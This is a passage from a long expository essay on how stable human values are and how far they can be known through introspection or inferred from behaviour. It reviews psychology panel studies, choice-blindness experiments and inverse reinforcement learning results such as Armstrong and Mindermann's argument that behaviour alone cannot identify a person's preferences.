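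Adults tend to keep the same rank relative to one another on these scales. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 19 publications covering 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Values changed a little, but rarely as theories predicted. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

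Younger people's values are less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, though the average importance of several values changed.

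These figures also contain noise. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that short studies have found average correlations of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people's values can change much in six weeks, so 0.75 is roughly the highest correlation the questionnaires allow. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.75 over one to two years. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures come from different studies and the longer studies followed people through upheavals such as migration or having children.

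People might also give stable answers because their picture of themselves stays fixed even if their values change. Dobewall and Aavik (2016) tested this in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* by having other people rate the participants' values. Over three years, these ratings were no less stable than self-ratings. This is some evidence that the stability is real, although the people rating them can have fixed pictures of the participants too.

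The changes add up over decades. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023) used an 18-year and a 26-year German panel. They found that all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40, with self-transcendence and conservation rising and self-enhancement falling. However, the longer panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, and those ratings could rise simply because people had reached the age of starting a family.

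Comparing old and young people at one moment is a poor substitute for following the same people over time, because the two groups also grew up in different periods. In the New Zealand study, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise it, older people rated conservation and self-transcendence higher than younger people did, but participants' own ratings of both fell on average over the three years.

At least some of the measured change within people is probably real, because it follows a pattern that independent errors on separate questions wouldn't produce. In *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), Anat Bardi and her co-authors found in four studies that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

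All of these studies measure how important people consider their values, which hardly tests how much of one thing they would give up for another. Those trade-offs were the least fixed part of people's preferences in the experiments on arbitrary prices. A woman may rate both helpfulness and success at 6 for twenty years without ever having a settled view about how much salary she would give up for a more useful job.

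### Do changed answers last?

Someone who changes an answer may have moved to a new view or may soon return to the old one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out a model for each case. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

answer now = last answer + new influences

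In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, and passing influences move her away from it only temporarily:

answer now = baseline + temporary influences

Three rounds of a survey are enough to compare the models. If people update, their second answer should predict their third, and the first should add nothing. If they have settled baselines, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well, because both are equally good evidence of the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the relative weight of the second answer, which should be near 1 if people update and 0.5 if they have settled baselines. They did this for 183 questions in the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years.

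Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the questions. Most of the estimated weights were between 0.5 and 0.6. One question with an above-average weight, 0.62, asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two rounds. If their answers had varied without any lasting change in their views, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again in the third round, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the others did so by chance, then about 37 people really changed, which is still under 2% of the sample.

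A settled disposition needn't be a firm opinion, because the settled model also fits someone who answers almost at random around a fixed average. Random error also pushes the estimated weight towards 0.5, so the method can miss some lasting change. But a second method gave a similar result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed each of the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home or went to bars.

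Four years may be too short to see slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer panels from five countries and a model that let each person's answers follow a gradual trend. That model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the changes he found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, so his conclusion conflicts less with Kiley and Vaisey's than it seems to. Across 609 questions, they found that change was common but usually small compared with the lasting differences between people.

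So adults do change, mostly slowly. But this evidence is about attitudes, which can change with people's beliefs even when their values don't.

### Do people foresee how much they will change?

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personality, Schwartz's basic values, or favourites such as music and food. Some predicted how they would answer in ten years, and others reported how they would have answered ten years earlier. In general, people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older said they had changed over the last one. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see now the band that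 had been their favourite ten years ago.

If Quoidbach and his co-authors are right, people planning for a future in which their values have changed will tend to underestimate the change. But people may exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. The researchers checked this for personality, using a panel of Americans who had taken a test twice about ten years apart, and found that the measured change was close to what people reported. They did not check this for values. The difference between two test scores also includes the random error in both, which makes change look larger than it is.

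The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose everyone rates adventure at 5 today and knows they are equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years. Their best single guess is 5, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero and an actual change of one point, even though nobody underestimated how much they would change. This explains the concert prices less easily, because someone who saw an even chance of losing interest in a band should offer less for the ticket. However, those prices came from a small group answering a hypothetical question. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the error is.

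### Reversals caused by delay

People can also switch preferences in a predictable way as a date comes closer. The psychologist James Mazur proposed a formula in 1987, after experiments with pigeons, that also fits many human choices:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward of size A after a delay of D days, and k measures how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards. Suppose Omar's k is 0.2 a day, and he can have either 50 dollars now or 80 dollars in five days. The 50 is worth 50 to him and the 80 is worth 80 / (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 40, so he takes the 50. If he considers the same choice 30 days before the smaller payment is due, the 50 is worth 50 / (1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 7.1, and the 80 is worth 80 / (1 + 0.2 × 35) = 10, so he prefers the 80. He will switch to preferring the 50 a little over three days before it is due.

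Omar's k and his liking for money have stayed the same, and only the date has changed. Discounting at a constant rate never produces this switch, because it multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. Adding 30 days shrinks both values by the same proportion, so whichever was larger stays larger.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein reported in 1995 that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. But giving different answers to two questions asked today doesn't prove that someone will change their mind when the day comes. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that the formula also describes a person who is unsure how likely a promised reward is to fall through. If Omar were unsure in this way, 30 days without trouble would make him more confident about the last five days. With k at 0.2, the 80 would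 then be worth 70 to him, and he would wait for it as planned.

Experimenters have to ask people again later to find out whether they really reverse their choices. Yoram Halevy did this in an experiment published in 2015, and more than half of the participants chose consistently over time. About half of the inconsistent participants had shown no special preference for early payment when asked at a single sitting, so the formula can't fully explain their reversals.

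### Changed tastes or changed circumstances?

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for the causes of changes in behaviour in prices, incomes or skills. They accepted that they could not prove this assumption directly, and defended it by showing how much they could explain with it.

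Stigler and Becker's main device was to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. Suppose a man listens to an hour of opera a week at thirty and six hours at fifty. On their account, he has always wanted musical enjoyment to the same degree, even though he seems to have acquired a taste for opera. Years of listening have taught him to get more enjoyment from each hour. Because the same amount of enjoyment now takes him less time, he seeks more of it.

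Some apparent changes clearly fit this account. In the data that Kiley and Vaisey used, the strongest evidence of updating was for a question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch. That evidence came mainly from the panel during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, so people were answering the same question about a different government.

An economist can always explain a change afterwards by supposing some unobserved price or skill, so a fair test has to measure circumstances separately. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow did something like this in 2012, using Americans who had moved between states where different grocery brands were popular. About 60% of the gap between the buying habits of the old state and the new one closed soon after a move, as Stigler and Becker would expect when shops and prices change. The rest lasted for years, so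 people who now had the same shops and prices bought different brands depending on where they had lived before. Past experience mattered, but Stigler and Becker could count it as a kind of accumulated skill, like the opera lover's.

A gain in skill should look different from a change in taste, though. If the man has learned to get more from opera, he should be better at following the plot or telling two performances apart. If he listens more with no such improvement, and has no more money or free time than before, a change of taste is the better explanation. Experiments that try to change values directly are another test, because they can leave prices, incomes and skills unchanged. Schuster and colleagues describe the evidence from such experiments as preliminary. In a 2014 experiment, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv had students read and write about reasons to care for others.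 The students then rated benevolence as more important, and still did four weeks later. They may partly have been giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Stigler and Becker would find it harder to explain why people kept giving up time or money for others long after such an experiment if they had learned nothing new about what their help achieves.

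## How well can people see their own values by looking inward?

Most long-running studies of values rely on people's own reports of how much tradition, achievement or caring for others matters to them. But someone can give the same wrong answer for thirty years. For example, a man might say his career comes first but keep turning down jobs that would take him away from his brother. Whether he could discover his mistake through introspection depends on how much of his own mind he can examine.

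### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. In their most famous study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

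Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who give reasons for their choices are mostly guessing. They look for a plausible cause of a choice like theirs, so they cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on the table. The guess will often be right, but a stranger could make the same guess, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the person looked inward to find it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

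Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a file about a job applicant, and varied five details in it, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. For judgements of her intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details, and their guesses correlated at 0.98. For how much the women liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate.

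Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stockings are also an odd test of self-knowledge. Because the pairs were identical, something other than quality had to decide the choice, and a shopper could be wrong about what that was while knowing exactly what she wants from stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the case concerns the causes of a decision, whereas people would introspect on the decision process itself.

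Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. So even on their view, a woman can know that she likes her job. But she may be wrong about why, and that matters because her values are the reasons she reaches when she keeps asking why. If she thinks she likes the work when she really likes her colleagues, she could accept a transfer that takes her away from them.

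### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they did not make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

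Participants spotted only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including those they claimed in later interviews to have noticed raised the total to at most 26%. These figures are a little high because anyone who catches one swap starts watching for others. Leaving out everything after a person's first catch lowers them to 8.2% and 20.4%, according to Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* People missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones, but they caught more when they had unlimited time to choose.

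Some of the reasons people gave were certainly false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he had picked her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as the woman's smile, even though the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn. Independent raters judged explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

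The same research group later got similar results with jam and tea. People caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tested 100 people on financial choices, and participants detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. When participants missed a swap, about 20% of their responses implied a real change of preference, but 62% kept to their original preference. This suggests that people can miss a swap without changing what they want.

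Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but added a guided interview for one of each participant's three swaps. The interviewer handed over the photograph face down and helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, asking what they had seen and felt and steering them away from general explanations. After the interview, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Without it, they did about as badly as participants in the original experiment.

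Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with skilled help. However, better memory is a simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement. Someone who has just spent several minutes recalling the face they chose is much more likely to notice that the photograph shows a different one, even if they have no insight into why they made their choice.

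People may also notice more swaps than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants also identified swaps they had not reported at the time. These results suggest that the original detection rates are too low as estimates of what people noticed. Grassi and colleagues go further, calling the results conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet, perhaps out of politeness or indifference. That is somewhat too strong, because a pupil could widen without the person becoming aware of anything wrong, and some of the comparisons used very few people, in one case 11.

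Even if participants noticed a swap and said nothing, the reasons they invented were still untrue. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people can make up reasons without hesitation, but weaker evidence that they don't know what they care about. Few people have a deep preference between two strangers' faces, and a participant might have formed one only when the experimenter asked for it.

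### Knowing one's own weights

Choosing between homes is closer to the choices that depend on people's values, because it involves giving up some of one good thing to get more of another. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how they make such trade-offs. They ran five studies with 723 people who made choices and 421 observers.

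Each chooser made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes. Two of the studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

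Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with weights that they estimated from the choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is how much of an attribute the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose Leila cares only about size, with a weight of 0.6, and quiet, with a weight of 0.3. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for quiet is worth 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 to her. One that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for quiet is worth 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57, so she picks the first. A single choice fits many different sets of weights, but a hundred choices narrow them down considerably.

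Only about 40% of participants did the full weighted sum, as Leila does. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone or giving equal weight to everything they cared about. Morris and colleagues allowed for these shortcuts in their models. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did the full sum, which probably made people seem more ignorant of their own choices than they were.

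For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between stated and estimated weights across the nine attributes. It averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported the whole method they had used, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

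These correlations alone don't answer Nisbett and Wilson, who would expect people to guess correctly that size matters in a home. So Morris and colleagues recruited observers, who each saw all of one chooser's choices and then judged that person's weights and method. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the choosers did not. Even so, the observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. For homes, the choosers' stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did, and for films five times as much.

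This test is harder than the one in the job-applicant experiment, where observers had only a brief description. If the choosers had just drawn conclusions from their own behaviour, or from common knowledge about what people look for in a home, the observers should have matched them.

The choosers might still have used private knowledge about themselves rather than introspection. For example, Leila may remember hating a small flat and conclude that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't rule out such explanations, but introspection seems the more likely source of most of the choosers' advantage.

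Decision scientists hadn't expected people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. But the scientists' average prediction for how many people would describe their own method correctly was almost exactly right.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of that variation is noise, because a correlation calculated from only nine attributes is imprecise. But people who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were not reliably more accurate, so people's sense that they understand themselves is poor evidence that they do.

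The results on homes and stockings can both be right, because people seem to know fairly well what they took into account but much less well what else affected them. In the study of homes, the table showed everything that distinguished one home from another, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They were then asked about considerations they had weighed. Nobody weighs the position of stockings, just as nobody in the experiments on arbitrary prices thought that a social security number made a keyboard worth more.

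Still, knowing these weights falls well short of knowing one's values. Leila might correctly report that nearby traffic counted heavily against a home, but her reason could be that she hates noise, fears for her small son's safety, or wants an address that would impress her parents. All three motives could produce the same hundred choices and the same weight. They would lead to different choices only if something changed, such as her son growing up or her parents moving abroad. The experimenters also picked the nine attributes, so if Leila most wants to live near her sister, the task could not reveal it.

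An accurate report also doesn't show that the weight existed before the experiment. Leila could construct a preference during the first ten choices, apply it to the other ninety, and describe it accurately. Morris and colleagues caution that people may use different weights when they choose a real home without the options laid out in a table.

### Wanting and liking

Instead of relying on the table, Leila could imagine herself in each home and notice how strongly she wants it. But Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking show that the strength of a desire can differ greatly from the pleasure of satisfying it, even though desire feels like a direct sign of what matters to us.

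Berridge and Terry Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do. In a study published in 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected rats with a drug that raises dopamine. When a cue associated with sugar appeared, these rats worked harder than usual to get some, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it.

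Rats can't report what they feel, so their facial expressions are only indirect evidence of pleasure. But wanting and liking can also diverge in people. In 2010 Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv reported that people who had failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won it, yet were more likely to trade it away once they had it. Failing to win apparently made them want the prize more and like it less. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated use of a drug makes the brain more sensitive to anything associated with it, so an addict's craving can grow even while the drug gives him less pleasure.

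How strongly someone wants a thing is an unreliable guide to how much it will satisfy them. Suppose a man feels a strong urge to look at his phone whenever it buzzes, but enjoys only about one message in twenty. If he judged by the urge, he would conclude that messages are among the most important things in his life. He would learn more by noticing how he feels after reading them.

Pleasure can also mislead people about what they value. A woman who sits up all night with a dying friend may enjoy none of it and still not want to be anywhere else. If neither the urge to do something beforehand nor the enjoyment afterwards is the same as valuing it, people need some way to decide how much weight each feeling deserves.

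### Treating feelings as evidence

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that people have beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be mistaken and can improve. They point to ordinary remarks, as when someone says she thought she wanted something but found it disappointing, or that she spent years following a social script instead of her own values. Someone who says this is claiming that she was wrong about her values, not just that her urges changed.

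Facts about the outside world don't by themselves settle what anyone should care about. Wentworth and Lorell say that people's evidence about their own values comes from felt reward, such as enjoyment or disgust. These feelings aren't themselves values, but people can draw conclusions about their values from them, much as they can conclude from a wet pavement that it has rained.

Their example is a diner who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then someone tells her that escamoles are ant larvae, and she feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Next she learns that it is healthy, which raises her opinion again without any new feeling, because she already believes that she values health. Finally, she reflects that putting any insect in her mouth would disgust her. Her disgust probably came from that reflex, so she partly reverses the drop in her opinion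 that it caused.

The last step is ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Suppose the diner starts out 30% confident that eating larvae goes against something she really cares about. She thinks she would feel disgust 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Once she feels disgusted, her confidence should rise to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

Then she realises that the reflex would disgust her 90% of the time in either case. Putting 0.9 in place of 0.1 gives

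(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3,

so she is back where she began. The man with the phone can reason in the same way. If months of buzzing would have given anybody that urge, the urge is little evidence that he values the messages.

The proposal also explains how people can be sincerely wrong about themselves for decades. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people account for their choices with theories they share with everyone around them. Someone could base his beliefs about his own values on these shared theories too, and keep believing that his career comes first because that is what ambitious men are supposed to think.

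But feelings might also change a person's values, not just provide evidence of them. Someone who finds coffee disgusting at sixteen and loves it at twenty may have acquired the taste by drinking it, in which case there was no hidden liking to discover at sixteen. One way to test this is to see what happens when a person learns that a feeling had an irrelevant cause. If the feeling worked only as evidence, its effect should disappear. The psychologist Martin Seligman once fell ill some hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise. The sauce still tasted terrible to him after he found out that he had stomach flu.

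Seligman could nonetheless judge that nothing was wrong with the sauce, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that their diner may still feel some disgust after deciding to discount it. So their account fits people's considered judgements about what they value better than it fits their likes and dislikes, which experience can train regardless of what they believe.

Replies to the proposal raised a more basic objection. Saying that people learn about their values implies that there is a fact to learn and that their beliefs get closer to it over time. The examples show desires shifting as people think and try things, but not converging on anything. When another reader asked what the real values were supposed to be, one of the proposal's authors answered that human values aren't a single thing, and that some of a person's estimates of value may correspond to something real while others don't. He compared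 such an estimate to a belief about where the dog is in an apartment, which can be wrong about the place and still be about a real dog, but only if there is a dog. He conceded that nobody yet understands what real thing estimates of value would be about.

That answer implies that people aren't always learning about something definite, and the evidence suggests this is right. The two groups in the noise experiment, for instance, never converged on a price, so they were probably not discovering one. But a few weeks' experience will probably correct most wrong guesses about whether someone enjoys escamoles or can bear a two-hour commute. Choosing between law and medicine is harder to classify, because nobody can try thirty years of each and compare, and either career would change the person's tastes.

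## Can a person's values be worked out from behaviour?

If people can't always find their values by introspection, an observer might do better by watching what they do. Economists infer preferences from choices, and computer scientists have a more general version of this called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It aims to use a record of someone's behaviour to infer their reward function, a numerical measure of how good each action is for them in each situation.

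### If people never made mistakes

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which a person always acts in the best way for her own reward function. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One of them is zero everywhere, because if all her options are equally good for her, whatever she does is optimal. So an observer who sees her work late, visit her mother and learn Greek can't strictly rule out that she is indifferent to all outcomes.

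Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Only the units and the zero point differ, as they can with utility functions.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two different motives would lead a person to act in the same way. If a cyclist's quickest road to work is also the prettiest, her daily route doesn't show whether she wants to save time or enjoy the scenery. An observer can find out more by closing the road and seeing which detour she takes. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely change where each action leads needs only a small number of such experiments to identify the reward function of someone who always acts optimally, apart from its units and zero point. However, no experiment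 can rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere, because a person who cares about nothing could do anything.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this example misleading. In some models of choice, people take better actions more often but not always, so someone who cared about nothing would act at random. The woman's thirty years of visits to her mother would then be strong evidence that she cares about something. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices.

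### Separating beliefs from values

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as values. Savage's theorem separates the two only on the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the person however the world turns out. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained in 1990 that without this assumption the same choices fit many combinations of beliefs and values.

Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1,000 if there is a drought next summer and one that pays £1,000 if there isn't. She may think a drought is as likely as not and value the money equally in both cases. Or she may think the chance of a drought is only one in four, but value the money three times as much if her crops fail. Either way the tickets tie, because in the second case

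1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1.

The farmer's choices tell an observer how these products of probability and value compare, but not how to split them into beliefs and values.

Assuming that money always has the same value doesn't solve the problem, because the answer can depend on the currency. For example, a trader might know that a dollar will be worth 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if its rival wins. He is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the first party wins and a dollar if the rival wins. If dollars are equally valuable to him in both cases, he thinks each party has an even chance. But he must also be indifferent between 100 yen if the first party wins and 200 yen if the rival does. If yen are equally valuable to him in both cases, he thinks the first party is twice as likely to win as its rival.

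*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) offers a solution that also uses the preferences a person would have if the probabilities were different. Suppose the farmer says she would much prefer the drought ticket if droughts came every second year. That suggests the money is worth more to her in a drought, and her actual choices then indicate how likely she thinks one is. But the method assumes that her hypothetical preferences are consistent with her actual ones, and an observer has to ask her about the hypothetical ones because she never acts on them.

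### Policy, planner and reward

People make mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't determine both.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, π, is a complete description of behaviour, which gives the action the person would take in every possible situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is the procedure, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a person's behaviour if

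p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise, so more observation can't help to work out the person's values.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour can therefore rule out combinations of a planner and a reward function, but never a reward function by itself.

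### Four explanations of one habit

Hugo, for example, spends some evenings with friends and others alone. He can choose whether to smoke on any evening, and he always smokes with friends and never alone. The table gives his rewards under four competing explanations of this behaviour.

| Situation and action | Indifferent | Fully rational | Fully anti-rational | Wants to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
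| With friends, smokes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| With friends, doesn't smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alone, smokes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alone, doesn't smoke | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If Hugo is indifferent, he cares about nothing, and his planner produces the same routine whatever his rewards are. If he is fully rational, he takes the action with the highest reward, and his rewards favour exactly what he does. If he is fully anti-rational, he takes the action with the lowest reward every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three explanations degenerate, and the same method produces them for any policy, however complicated.

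Hugo's friends would probably prefer the explanation in the last column, in which he would rather not smoke at all. In that explanation, his planner picks the better action when he is alone but copies other people when he has company. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in both situations, so watching him for another year wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

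Scientists often have several theories that fit all their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Take any explanation that fits Hugo's behaviour, including the true one. A few more lines of code will apply its planner to its reward function, which gives his policy. A few further lines turn that policy into a degenerate explanation. For example, the code can assign a reward of 1 to everything Hugo does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest number. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

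K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c,

where c is the length of the extra code. A description of everything a person would ever do is enormous, and c is tiny by comparison. The degenerate explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

Favouring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward in the last column, so that Hugo would rather smoke everywhere. If his planner also reverses the signs before using them, his behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only two more minus signs.

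Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that sensible explanations are much longer than degenerate ones, because they must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, a full explanation would have to specify why the number affected the price of chocolates more than the price of wine. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the inequality above shows that a sensible explanation can be at most slightly simpler than a degenerate one.

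Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible. Taking running time into account doesn't remove the indifferent explanation, which takes no longer to run than the behaviour. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate explanations but allows mixtures of them, such as one in which Hugo is indifferent on some evenings and fully rational on others.

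### What the ambiguity can cost

The problem matters most to someone who wants to help. Suppose Hugo's sister can either hide his cigarettes or buy him more. One of these is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but she has no idea which. Her regret is how far the result falls short of the best she could have achieved for him. If she guesses wrongly, it is 1 − (−1) = 2. If she tosses a coin, the average result is 0 and her expected regret is 1. No other method can guarantee a lower expected regret, so the best she can do is halve the worst possible regret.

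Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever policy a helper follows, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible. This describes the worst case, and most helpers know something about the person. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this knowledge can't come from the person's behaviour alone.

### An agent with buttons

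In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that is programmed only to press button 0 repeatedly and to switch buttons when an outsider presses a button marked X. The first press of X switches it to button 1, and the next switches it back. The machine might want to press button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case X frees it, as if from annoying social obligations. Or it might always do what it wants, in which case X changes which button gives it pleasure.

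People's behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a woman went to church every Sunday in her village but stopped when she moved to a city. Her new job may be keeping her from something she values, the move may have freed her from her parents' expectations, or city life may have changed what she cares about.

One reader compared the machine to a retractable pen and asked why we shouldn't say that it has no values. That seems right for the machine, since nothing in its program represents a goal. Armstrong replied that many human values are similar, because considerations that may be irrelevant can sway them. Another reader suggested studying chess programs that have unusual goals, such as keeping both bishops. But Armstrong pointed out that if a program protects its bishops, its goal might be to keep them, or its goal might be to win and it might overestimate how useful bishops are.

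### Shared ideas of what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone.

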